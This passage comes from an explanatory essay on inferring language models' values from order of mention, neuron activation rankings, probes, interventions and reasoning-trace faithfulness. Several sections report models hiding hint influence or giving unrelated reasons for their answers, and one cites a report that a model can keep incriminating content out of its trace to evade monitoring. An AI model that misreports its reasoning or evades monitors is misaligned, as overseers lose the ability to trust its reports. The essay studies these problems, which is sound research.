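Let $r(i)$ be the position of neuron $i$ in the list and $E$ the set of neurons with an ethics label. The main scores for neurons are

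$$\text{First Rank} = \min_{i \in E} r(i) \qquad \text{Top-10 Density} = \frac{|\{i \in E : r(i) \le 10\}|}{10}$$

$$\text{Priority Ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the strongest neuron in } E}{\text{score of the strongest neuron of all}}$$

For the standard trolley prompt with a lever, the highest-ranked neuron with an ethics label was fourth, so First Rank was 4. Two of the top ten neurons had the label, so Top-10 Density was 0.20. The strongest ethics neuron scored 62 percent as high as the strongest neuron overall, so the Priority Ratio was 0.62.

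Transluce also groups neurons with similar descriptions into *clusters* and gives each cluster a title. For the same prompt, the leading clusters concerned medical and scientific terms (172 neurons), railways (113), mathematics (110), law (89) and the Bible (82). A cluster about philosophy and ethics came eighth, with 77. If $r_c$ is the position of cluster $c$ and $N_c$ is the number of neurons in it, the two rank scores for clusters are

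$$\text{Displacement Index} = r_{\text{first}} - 1 \qquad \text{Weighted Moral Fraction} = \sum_{c\ \text{moral}} \frac{N_c}{r_c}$$

where $r_{\text{first}}$ is the position of the first cluster whose title matches the word rule. If the philosophy cluster is that one, the Displacement Index is 7, because seven other clusters stand above it. The cluster adds 77/8, or 9.6, to the Weighted Moral Fraction, and would have added 77 in first place. Despite its name, this score isn't a fraction and can be far greater than 1. Its discount is the same division by rank that reciprocal rank applies to text.

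The neuron list is sorted by activation score. In June 2026 Dasdan and colleagues described the cluster list as sorted by activation too, but the clusters they quote are ordered from largest to smallest, and in their October revision they refer to the "largest" clusters. A cluster can therefore come first because many neurons have similar descriptions, even if none of them is especially active.

### What the audit found

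These are the averages from the June text, with the median for First Rank:

| Prompts | Ethics labels among all neurons | First Rank | Top-10 Density | Priority Ratio | Displacement Index | Weighted Moral Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (17) | 5.1% | 9 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| Role-play (6) | 5.7% | 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| Trolley, mechanism varies (15) | 5.3% | 3 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 6.5 | 38.6 |
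| Trolley, people vary (16) | 5.3% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 8.9 | 22.2 |

About one neuron in twenty has an ethics label, whatever the prompt. But the first ethics-labeled neuron ranks much nearer the top for both groups of trolley prompts than for the mixed prompts. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002 for the trolley prompts that vary the mechanism compared with the mixed prompts).

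The clusters give different results from First Rank. The trolley prompts that vary the people score slightly worse than the mixed prompts on the Displacement Index, but much better on First Rank. A role-play about a biased crime-prediction system had the largest share of neurons in moral clusters of any prompt, 21 percent, but its first ethics-labelled neuron ranked fifteenth.

Even the neuron scores can rank the same two prompts in opposite orders. The prompt about the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing an overpriced drug to save his wife, has a First Rank of 3 and a Top-10 Density of 0.30, compared with 9 and 0.10 for a prompt asking how the model learned ethics. The order reverses on Priority Ratio, where the Heinz prompt scores 0.33 and the ethics prompt scores 0.75. That ratio depends partly on whichever neuron ranks first, and several of the strongest neurons in the audit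 respond to formatting.

In June, Dasdan and colleagues emphasised that other subjects dominate the top of the list, since eight of the top ten neurons are about something else even in trolley prompts. But if 5 percent of neurons have an ethics label, a random order would put an average of only 0.5 of them in the top ten, a density of 0.05, and the median position of the first would be about 14. Compared with a random order, ethics ranks somewhat high in the mixed prompts and very high in the trolley prompts. The October revision makes the same comparison for density. In the trolley prompts, ethics labels are about four times as frequent in the top ten as in the whole list.

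A rough version of this check also works for clusters. Moral clusters hold 10 to 13 percent of the neurons. If they make up a similar share of the clusters, a random order would put seven to nine other clusters ahead of the first moral one, on average. The observed averages run from 6.5 to 8.9, so the "displacement" is about what a random order would produce.

### How the cut-off changes the density

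The choice to count ten neurons is arbitrary. Dasdan and colleagues call ten a convenient round number and report the same broad pattern with cut-offs of 5 and 20, with densities of around 0.10 for the mixed and role-play prompts and 0.20 for the trolley prompts. Their published ranks show that the results for individual prompts do change with the cut-off. Of the 17 mixed prompts, 6 have an ethics label in the top five, 11 in the top ten and 13 in the top twenty. The immigration policy prompt, whose first ethics label is in eighth place, has a density of zero with a cut-off of 5 and 0.10 with a cut-off of 10.

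As the cut-off grows, the density approaches the overall share of about 5 percent, because the cut-off eventually includes the whole list. A single neuron also affects the density more when the list is short. One label adds 0.20 in the top five, 0.10 in the top ten, and 0.05 in the top twenty.

That is a serious problem here because so much depends on one neuron, L16/N3837 (neuron 3837 in layer 16). Transluce describes it as responding to ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, which nearly summarizes the trolley problem. If that neuron is in the top ten for most trolley prompts, removing its label would cut their average density from about 0.20 to slightly over 0.10, the level of the other groups. Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge in the October revision that their ranking results are sensitive to how they label this neuron.

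So the trolley result may be largely due to a unit that recognises trolley problems. People write about these problems so often that such a unit wouldn't be surprising, but recognising one doesn't show that the model gives ethics priority.

### Why a rank is not a place in a sequence

First Rank measures where ethics places among a model's activations, so a First Rank of 3 doesn't mean that the model got to ethics after two other topics. Dasdan and colleagues encouraged that misreading in June by writing that the model "traverses" non-moral clusters before it reaches a moral one. One of their tables also put the place of ethics in the written reasoning of Claude ("first") and Gemini ("last") beside its place among Llama's activations ("rank 278").

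The ranking doesn't reflect the order in which the network computes. This model processes text token by token, and for each token the signal passes through the layers from layer 0 to layer 31. A neuron's score is its highest activation on any token that Transluce's filters let through, rescaled so that different neurons can be compared. The top-ranked neuron could therefore have peaked on the last word of the answer, and the tenth-ranked neuron on the first word of the prompt.

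A neuron's depth doesn't help much either. On average, the ethics-labelled neurons were in layers 15 to 16, in the middle of the network, for every group of prompts. Neurons in early layers, such as the layer 0 neurons for "junction" and "cargo", are closer to the raw words, which isn't the same as being considered first.

A very active neuron with a high score may still have almost no effect on the answer, because its effect also depends on what later layers do with its output.

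### Reading the prompt or writing the answer

The scores also combine activity from the prompt and the answer. If someone ran the school-lunch question through the same procedure and a neuron for farm animals came third, the neuron might have responded to the word "chicken" in the parent's message. It might have become active before the model wrote anything, which would support the third view. Or it might have peaked while the model was writing its last sentence, about outdoor eggs. In that case, the activation list would only repeat what the text already showed, but rank the hens third instead of last.

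The exported data don't include the token at which each neuron peaked, so nobody can separate these cases afterwards. A study of what is active *before* a model mentions a consideration would have to record activations on the prompt alone, or up to the token where the consideration first appears.

Each ranking also rests on one generated answer per prompt. The lever version of the trolley problem appears in two of the audit's groups, with the same words and slightly different spacing, so it serves as a near-repeat. The first ethics label ranked fourth in one run and second in the other, with densities of 0.20 and 0.30 respectively, and the two top-ten lists shared six neurons. One pair can't establish how noisy the scores are in general, but it suggests that small differences between single prompts mean little.

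The audit included no ordinary prompts for comparison. A question about planning school lunches might also produce ethics labels on 5 percent of neurons. The figure would then reflect the word rule and the kinds of neurons in the network rather than how the network responds to moral questions.

### The wording of the prompt again

Looking inside the network doesn't get away from the influence of the question. When the trolley prompt described people as "tied up", Llama's clusters included one about medical restraint and bondage. A scenario about cannibalism on a spaceship brought up cooking. In the prompts that always used a lever, a neuron for pulling levers and triggers was among the five strongest unlabelled neurons in 7 cases of 16, compared with 1 of 15 when the mechanism varied. (The researchers chose that neuron after looking at the data, so its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence.)

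In June, Dasdan and colleagues used such cases to propose that a prompt's wording selects a *frame*, such as sport, medicine or law, and that the model reaches its moral conclusion within that frame. This might well be true, but a prompt about railways should activate neurons for railways in any system that understands it, including one that gives great weight to the people on the track. To show that the frame decides the conclusion, someone would have to change the frame and find that the conclusion changes too.

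Explicit moral vocabulary didn't reliably bring ethics to the top of the ranking. A prompt that asked the model to rank care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity had its first ethics label in 78th place, the lowest of all 54 prompts, while the spaceship scenario had one in second place. In October the researchers conjectured more specifically that a concrete choice about harming identifiable people raises ethics-related activity. Testing this would require prompts that describe such a choice without resembling a trolley problem.

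### What changed between June and October

In June the question was whether ethics-related features are "computationally privileged" when a model processes a dilemma. In the October revision, Dasdan and colleagues ask instead how common the labelled neurons are, how active they are, and how their prominence varies. Several of the claims changed along with the question:

| Subject | June 2026 | October revision |
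|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the 31 trolley prompts | The model always favours saving the five | 19 recommend intervening, 1 recommends against it, 11 give no definite recommendation |
| Neuron L16/N3837 | Stable across temperatures | The data support no claim about stability across temperatures |
| Agreement between neurons and clusters | Evidence that the pattern is real | Not independent, since both use the same descriptions and word rule |
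| Sports clusters in the mixed prompts | In the top ten for 10 of 17 | In the top ten for 8 of 17 |
| Frame selection | One mechanism behind all the results | One hypothesis among several |

The new count of verdicts weakens the earlier argument the most. In June, the researchers thought the model's verdicts were unanimous and tried to explain why. They leaned towards the idea that the model was simply counting, five being more than one. But 11 of the 31 answers gave no definite recommendation, so there is much less unanimity to explain. The researchers' October list of possible explanations still includes counting, along with overlap in vocabulary, genuine sensitivity to the setting, and learned caution about named groups.

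The revision also separates four things an audit can try to measure: prevalence, ranking, behaviour and causal contribution. For the hens, prevalence is how many of the listed neurons concern farm animals, and ranking is how strongly those neurons respond compared with the rest. Behaviour is what the model writes or recommends, and causal contribution is whether the farm-animal activity changes that behaviour. Dasdan and colleagues measured the first three and accept that none of them identifies the fourth. They had also disclaimed causal conclusions in June, but a claim that ethics is or isn't privileged in the computation needs causal evidence.

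### What a successful probe establishes

A probe avoids the word rule, because the researcher starts from examples instead of descriptions. One simple kind takes the average activations for two sets of sentences and subtracts one from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{good}} - \bar h_{\text{bad}} \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations that a layer produces for sentence $x$. The difference $v$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a sentence scores high if its activations point in that direction.

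If a probe sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that simple arithmetic can extract. But the probe may have learned something that accompanies the intended concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe trained to distinguish texts about battery farms from texts about tax law might detect animals or barns, and still look like an excellent detector of animal suffering.

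*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) gives a good example of a probe that passes its first tests and then turns out to measure two things. The researchers built directions for moral goodness, good grammar and high price, using 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions for the moral direction. All three did well on new material. The moral direction agreed with human ratings of 464 scenarios, the grammar direction separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, and none of the three tracked irrelevant qualities such as the size of animals.

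They then wrote sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently, such as a correct sentence about donating a kidney and a garbled one about the same act. People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, scores on the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75 in the layer with the most overlap. The grammar probe was partly measuring morality, which the ordinary tests had not shown.

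The model's answers show the same confusion. Asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its price estimates correlated more with the morality of an action in the sentence (0.73) than with the object's price (0.24). Cho and colleagues found that morality affected grammar ratings mainly in open models, but it also affected price estimates in some commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 nano.

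The confusion was mostly one-way, since the models' moral ratings stayed close to human ones, but it still matters when ranking considerations by internal activity. A probe for "good value" might respond to eggs from hens kept outdoors because the model represents them as kind, and a researcher would then conclude that the model was considering cost.

### Moral content, approval and the word "morally"

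A component that looks moral may also respond to something broader. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using 14 open models, including the one in the Llama audit. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed by another standard, such as prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. A third set described better and worse things that didn't involve anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

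The researchers showed each phrase both with the ending "is morally" and with just "is". They focused on *attention heads*, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from one version of a pair into the other and recorded how much the model's judgment changed. They had already picked the ten heads in each model that looked most related to morality on a separate set of prompts.

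Those heads were not specific to morality. With "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about manners, prudence and other non-moral topics (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The heads also responded when something good or bad simply happened to a person. The models seem to use largely the same components to evaluate a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

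Liga and colleagues also examined *features*, the patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds by breaking activations down into a few recurring parts. The features that had separated moral prompts from neutral ones responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to the content of the phrase. The same could be true of some neurons that Transluce describes with words like "ethical dilemmas". Ranking them might then mainly show that the conversation contained ethical vocabulary.

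The models can still distinguish morals from manners. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' category the highest probability at least 81 percent of the time. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers also used a *lens*, a method that estimates from the middle layers which words the model is heading towards. The lens distinguished moral pairs from the others even when the prompt asked only whether something was good or bad.

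That last result is the best support here for the third view, because the moral category was active inside the network even though the model wasn't prompted for it. However, the result covers only phrases of a few words and models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

### Changing the activations

Interventions can test whether a model uses what a probe finds. When Liga and colleagues removed the output of the ten heads, the models' preference for the better version of a pair fell by between a fifth and a quarter. On 400 everyday scenarios from another benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

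Information about the *category* had much less influence. In seven of the eight models, removing the direction that the lens associated with moral words, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 percent. So the network can represent that something is a moral matter in a form that is easy to read, but use only a little of that information in reaching a verdict.

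Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a direction to its activations. Liga and colleagues found one direction that shifted moral judgments in all 14 models, but it also shifted judgments about manners and the quality of objects. A researcher who had tested it only on moral prompts would probably have called it a moral direction. Much of the earlier work carries the same risk. Liga and colleagues review seven studies of moral components, some of which switched off neurons or steered with features, and only one of the seven compared moral content with another kind of norm.

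Cho and colleagues used an intervention to test whether entanglement causes the odd ratings. With $\hat v$ as the moral direction scaled to length 1, the general form is

$$h' = h - \lambda\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ deletes the moral part of the activations, and $\lambda = 2$ reverses it. Deleting it gave unreliable results, so the researchers reversed it and report that this repaired the confusion with grammar and price. This is good evidence that the direction affects the ratings, but weaker evidence about how much it contributes in normal use, because reversing a signal does more than remove it.

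These experiments measure one-word completions and numerical ratings, which differ considerably from an open answer about school lunches. To connect them with order of mention, a researcher could find a direction for animal welfare, check that it isn't just a direction for approval or for the word "animal", and remove it while the model plans the week's lunches. Comparing a hundred plans made with the direction and a hundred made without it would show whether the model mentions the hens less often or later, and whether its choice of eggs changes. Another hundred plans, made with a random direction removed, would show how much of any difference comes from altering the network at all.

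## The case that any single measure shows only part of the reasoning

Suppose someone runs the experiment with the animal-welfare direction, and the plans made without it never mention hens but still recommend outdoor eggs. The text suggests that the model has stopped considering animals, but the choice of eggs suggests that it hasn't. On the fourth view of order of mention, we don't have to choose which result is the true one. Each reflects only some features of how the model arrived at its plan, so neither can settle what the model values.

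### Many processes, one result

A measure reduces everything that happened while a model produced its answer to something much simpler, such as a rank, a purchase or an activation score. Many different processes can therefore lead to the same result, and someone who has only the result can't tell which one occurred. This matters whenever the possible processes would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

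A *projection* here is a view that keeps some features of a thing and loses others. A coin and a ball can cast the same round shadow, and measuring the shadow more precisely won't show which one cast it. Likewise, a thousand more lunch plans would give a more precise first rank for animal welfare but wouldn't show why it holds that rank.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes part of this argument. It points out that a model can use its trace to reach an answer, or answer straight from the prompt and write a trace that happens to fit. The trace matches the answer in both cases, so comparing them can't show which happened. Altering the trace can, because the answer should change only if the model depends on the trace.

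Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make a similar point about single steps in a trace. While working on a geometry problem, a small model wrote twice that it might have made an error and should check. The two sentences sound equally important, but one check left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 percent.

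### Two models with the same list

Order of mention has this problem even under ideal conditions. Imagine two models, P and Q, that choose lunches by adding up weighted gains and losses, and that always list their considerations in order of weight:

| Model | Animal welfare | Cost | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Models P and Q both list welfare, then cost, then taste, so any score based only on rank is the same for both. Suppose they are offered eggs that are one unit better on welfare but one unit worse on both cost and taste. With P's weights, the eggs score 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.20, so P rejects them. With Q's weights, they score 0.90 − 0.06 − 0.04 = +0.80, so Q buys them. The lists show the order of the weights but not how far apart they are.

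Decision analysts often have to guess weights from a ranking. One common method uses *rank-order centroid weights*, which are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking and add up to 1. For $n$ considerations, the weight at rank $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

With three considerations, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The eggs score +0.22 for both models, which correctly predicts Q's choice but not P's.

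A model buys these eggs exactly when welfare has more than half of the total weight, which is true of three quarters of the sets of weights that fit the ranking. The guess would therefore usually be right if all those sets were equally common. But nobody knows how weights are distributed among real models, or whether models use anything like fixed weights.

The guess also depends on how the coder divides up the considerations. Splitting taste into flavour, texture and appearance would make a list of five and lower the weight for first place to 0.46. If the eggs were a unit worse on each of the other four, the method would now predict that both models reject them.

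P and Q can also make the same choice despite the difference between them. If the outdoor eggs cost more but taste the same, they score +0.05 for P and +0.84 for Q, and both models buy them. A probe that detects whether animal welfare is present in the activations could also give the same result for both.

A third model, T, shows why the ideal conditions matter. T learned from food articles to write about welfare, cost and taste in that order, but it always buys the cheapest eggs. Its lists match those of P and Q, so a list doesn't even show that a model values welfare more than cost unless something else connects the list to the model's choices.

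### Measures that disagree in practice

Different measures of the same model have given different results. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise documents, including abstracts of medical trials and transcripts of meetings, in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less room drops the least important information first. They broke the content into questions, such as what treatment a trial tested, and scored how much of each answer the summary still contained.

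They then asked the models to rate the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5, and asked 18 people with relevant expertise, including physicians, to do likewise. The average correlations were:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A model's summaries, repeated | 0.98 |
| A model's ratings, repeated | 0.45 |
| Summaries and the model's own ratings | 0.33 |
| Models' ratings and people's ratings | 0.32 |
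| Models' summaries and people's ratings | 0.24 |

Each model was very consistent about what it kept in its summaries, but its own ratings predicted those choices poorly. In one example, physicians rated a trial's statistical results 5 and a model rated them 4, but the model's summaries implied a rating of only 2.5.

Noise explains some of the disagreement. Two unreliable measures can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing, and on these averages the highest correlation we could expect is roughly $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.45}$, or 0.66. The observed correlation of 0.33 is about half that. The match between summaries and people's ratings is also weaker than it looks, because a baseline that selected content at random reached 0.22. However, Trienes and colleagues caution against treating the human ratings as a gold standard, because people may not summarise the way they rate.

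This study concerns which information a model keeps and does not test order of mention, but its method would transfer easily. Someone could ask for the school-lunch plan in 200 words, then 50, then 20, and record at which length the model stops mentioning the hens. The 20-word plan might keep only an allergy warning that came last in the 200-word plan.

### Reasons before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two people or groups. They compared what the models wrote when told to reason step by step before choosing with what they wrote when told to choose first and then explain.

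A second language model labelled the reasons with 16 categories. Half of these concerned outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half concerned duties, such as treating people equally. The score runs from −1, if every reason concerns duties, to +1, if every reason concerns outcomes. It averaged +0.05 for reasons written before the choice and +0.23 for reasons written after. The earlier reasons were more duty-based than the later ones but still leaned slightly towards outcomes on average. However, the abstract describes them as tending to favour duties.

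The choices differed too. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger one 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for models that chose first and explained afterwards. So the models that chose first wrote more about outcomes but saved the larger group less often. Across models, reasons written before a choice also tracked the choice more closely than reasons written after it.

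The two kinds of reasons come from separate prompts and accompany separate decisions, so the experiment doesn't show a model reasoning in one way and then misdescribing that reasoning. The earlier reasons also don't represent every kind of trace, since most of these models wrote them only because the prompt told them to. The score averaged about +0.09 in six models trained to write a trace by default, and −0.08 in similar models without that training.

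The published formula gives the reason at rank $j$ a weight of $1/j$, the same discount as reciprocal rank. But the labelling model assigns the ranks, so they may not match the order in which the reasons appeared. The preprint by Samway and colleagues reports the same averages but defines the score without weights, so it is unclear how much the weighting matters. The score is evidence about the mix of reasons in a text, and only indirectly about their order.

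### Do traces report what influenced the answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters to anyone who would rather score the order of considerations in a trace than in an answer because they think the trace is closer to the model's thinking.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites results from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In Young's own test of 12 open models, the rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

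In the same experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions tend to be too short to mention it. Either way, someone who coded only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements in the traces.

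The explanations a model gives afterward can be even less complete. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the content of a trace reliably changed the answers of three open models. When the researchers asked the models why their answers had left something out, the models often gave an unrelated reason. They acknowledged the actual reason between 1 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how objectionable the reason was.

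Hints test whether a trace leaves out an influence. A trace can also contain a great deal that had no influence, and Du and colleagues measured this step by step. They define a step's importance as its *advantage*:

$$A = P(\text{final answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{final answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

The researchers estimated both probabilities by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In the lunch example, the final answer could be whether the plan includes outdoor eggs. If the chance of reaching the same answer is 30 percent before the sentence about hens and 80 percent after it, the sentence has an advantage of 0.50.

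When a small Qwen model worked on maths problems, only about 2 percent of its steps changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1. Other language models, asked to find those steps by reading the text, did better than random guessing but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on correct ones. A coder who reads a trace and marks the important considerations may have the same difficulty.

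In one test, the model made moral judgements about 100 everyday disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of its traces contained at least one step that affected the verdict. Given a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with it 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of its traces contained such a step. Most of the traces with the hint were still full of moral reasoning, but it usually didn't affect the verdict.

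Advantage is also a partial measure. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would have reached the same answer anyway. Suppose a model is so committed to hen welfare that it recommends outdoor eggs 99 percent of the time, whatever it has written so far. No sentence about hens can then raise that probability by much, so the method would find nothing important in the trace. It could therefore have the most trouble detecting the values a model holds most firmly.

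Internal measures also conflict with traces. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when they settled on an answer, and compared this with when they stated it in their traces. The two often differed, most commonly because the model had already settled and went on writing. If a model has settled on its eggs by the second line of a trace, we can learn little about how it chose them from the order of the considerations that follow. But the internal estimate measures only when the model settles on an answer, and may miss beliefs that the network stores in a more complicated form.

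The problem may be getting worse in the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its trace better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

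### When agreement between measures counts

If every measure is partial, it makes sense to use several and see whether they agree. Psychologists face the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which they can measure only indirectly. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks: different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (*convergent validity*), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (*discriminant validity*).

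Suppose a researcher scores 30 models on how often they mention animals and cost in lunch plans, and on how often they buy products that spare animals. These invented correlations show what success and failure would look like:

| Scores compared | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of animals and purchases that spare animals | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mentions of animals and mentions of cost | 0.10 | 0.70 |

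In the failed case, mention rates correlate more strongly with each other than with purchases, probably because some models write longer answers and so mention more of everything. A researcher who looked only at mentions of animals would have mistaken talkativeness for concern for animals. The grammar probe that partly measured morality failed the discriminant check in a similar way.

First ranks create the opposite problem. If animals move up a list, another consideration has to move down, which pushes the correlation between the two considerations' ranks below zero even if the models' values are unrelated. A low correlation between first ranks is therefore weak evidence of discriminant validity.

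Agreement is also weak evidence if two measures share a source of error. Let $v$ be how much a model values animal welfare, $s$ an error that affects both measures, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ errors that affect only one each:

$$X = v + s + e_1 \qquad Y = v + s + e_2$$

If these parts are independent and the two separate errors have the same variance, the correlation between the measures is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

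Now suppose the models don't differ in how much they value welfare, so $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is zero. If the shared and separate errors are equally large, the measures still correlate at 0.50. For instance, one coder might count every use of "free-range" as concern for animals, even praise for the taste of free-range eggs. Scores from traces and answers would then agree because the coder made the same mistake in both. Dasdan and colleagues' rankings of neurons and clusters had the same weakness.

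*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of coder can matter. Young applied three automated coders to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second accepted every match from that search and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

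The phrase search found acknowledgements in 74 percent of traces, the panel method in 83 percent, and Claude in 70 percent. For hints that appealed to an authority or to the user's opinion, the phrase search and the panel method nearly matched, at 96.8 and 97.3 percent, mostly because the panel method keeps everything the search finds. Claude, which worked independently, found acknowledgements in only 53.9 percent of those traces.

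Much of this disagreement is over whether a trace g gave a consideration weight or only mentioned it. For the same hints, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected. The choice of coder also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve with the panel method and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any of the three coders is correct, and recommends reporting the range.

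A second coding may not be independent just because a different language model does it. In a 30-case pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that the result of comparing two models depended on which model judged them, even though both judges came from the same family. Judges from the same family may also make the same mistakes, which comparing their judgments would not reveal. For the lunch plans, a better check would combine measures that go wrong for different reasons, such as human coding of the text and a record of what the model buys.

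### What a partial measure can rule out

The many-to-one argument seems to prove too much, because it applies to every measurement. A thermometer under the tongue can give the same reading for a child with a fever and a child who has just drunk hot soup. Parents still use thermometers, because a normal reading makes a high fever unlikely, and if the reading is high they can ask about soup. The usefulness of a measure depends on which explanations its result excludes and whether something else can exclude the rest.

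The example of P and Q shows how quickly this can narrow down a model's possible weights. Three considerations have six possible orders. If a model lists its considerations by weight, and all sets of weights are equally likely beforehand, its list rules out five sixths of them. Its refusal of the outdoor eggs then rules out three quarters of the rest, because this means welfare can't have more than half of the weight. That leaves 1 in 24 of the original sets, including P's. On its own, the refusal would have ruled out only a quarter of the sets.

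This calculation works only if the list reflects the weights, and T's list doesn't. The researcher can test for this by changing the situation, but not by collecting more lists. If the researcher lowers the price of outdoor eggs, a model like P should at some point start buying them while they still cost a little more than the others. T would buy them only once they were the cheapest.

Traces may also be more informative for some tasks than others. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and others, which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. This gives some reason to trust traces on difficult maths, but less reason to trust them on a lunch plan, which the model could probably write without a trace.

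Given these limits, *Measuring AI Reasoning* asks anyone who uses reasoning traces as evidence to test and report whether the traces represent the process behind the answer. It treats unfaithful traces as a problem for research to solve. It would be reasonable to apply the same standard to order of mention. A researcher who infers a model's values from which considerations it mentions first could at least check whether that order predicts one thing other than text.

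### Is there anything behind the pattern?

On a *dispositional* account of values, to value animal welfare is to be disposed to raise it, weigh it and act on it in suitable circumstances, much as a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped. If so, there may be no hidden fact about what the model really values behind its text, choices and activations, although talk of partial views suggests there is one. The working definition of a value as a stable tendency is already close to the dispositional account.

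On this account, P and Q still have different values because they would make different choices about eggs. But two models that would write and choose alike in every possible situation would count as having the same values, whatever numbers they used internally. A single measure is then limited because it samples so little of what a model would do. Lunch plans are a small part of that behavior, and the measure uses only the order in which the plans raise considerations.

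*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* describes a test that fits this account well. A researcher changes the factors in the prompt that a trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as the trace implied. Suppose a trace recommends outdoor eggs because the hens suffer less, and the researcher adds that hens on both farms live in the same conditions. The model's behaviour fits the reason it gave if it switches to the cheaper eggs, but not if it still recommends paying extra for the label.

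Passing this test once leaves many situations untested, and two models that have behaved alike so far may behave differently in the next one. So evidence about activations is still useful to someone who accepts the dispositional account. They can use it to predict what a model would do in new situations without treating it as a record of the model's hidden values.

On this account, when measures disagree, as they did for the models in the travel-booking test, there may be no further answer to whether the models *really* value animal welfare. They are disposed to recognise the concern when asked and to act on it when an operator signals that it matters. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to count as a value.

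## Whether early considerations drive a model's choices

A model planning a lunch can usually address nutrition, cost and hen welfare without having to choose between them. This is harder when the model has to buy the food on a fixed budget and eggs from outdoor hens cost more. If raising a consideration early shows that the model values it, the model should tend to favor the considerations it raises first when they conflict with others.

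### Working out priorities from conflicts

To infer priorities from choices, researchers set considerations against each other in pairs and count the wins. The usual way to turn the wins into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which also underlies Elo ratings in chess. It gives each consideration a strength $\theta$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

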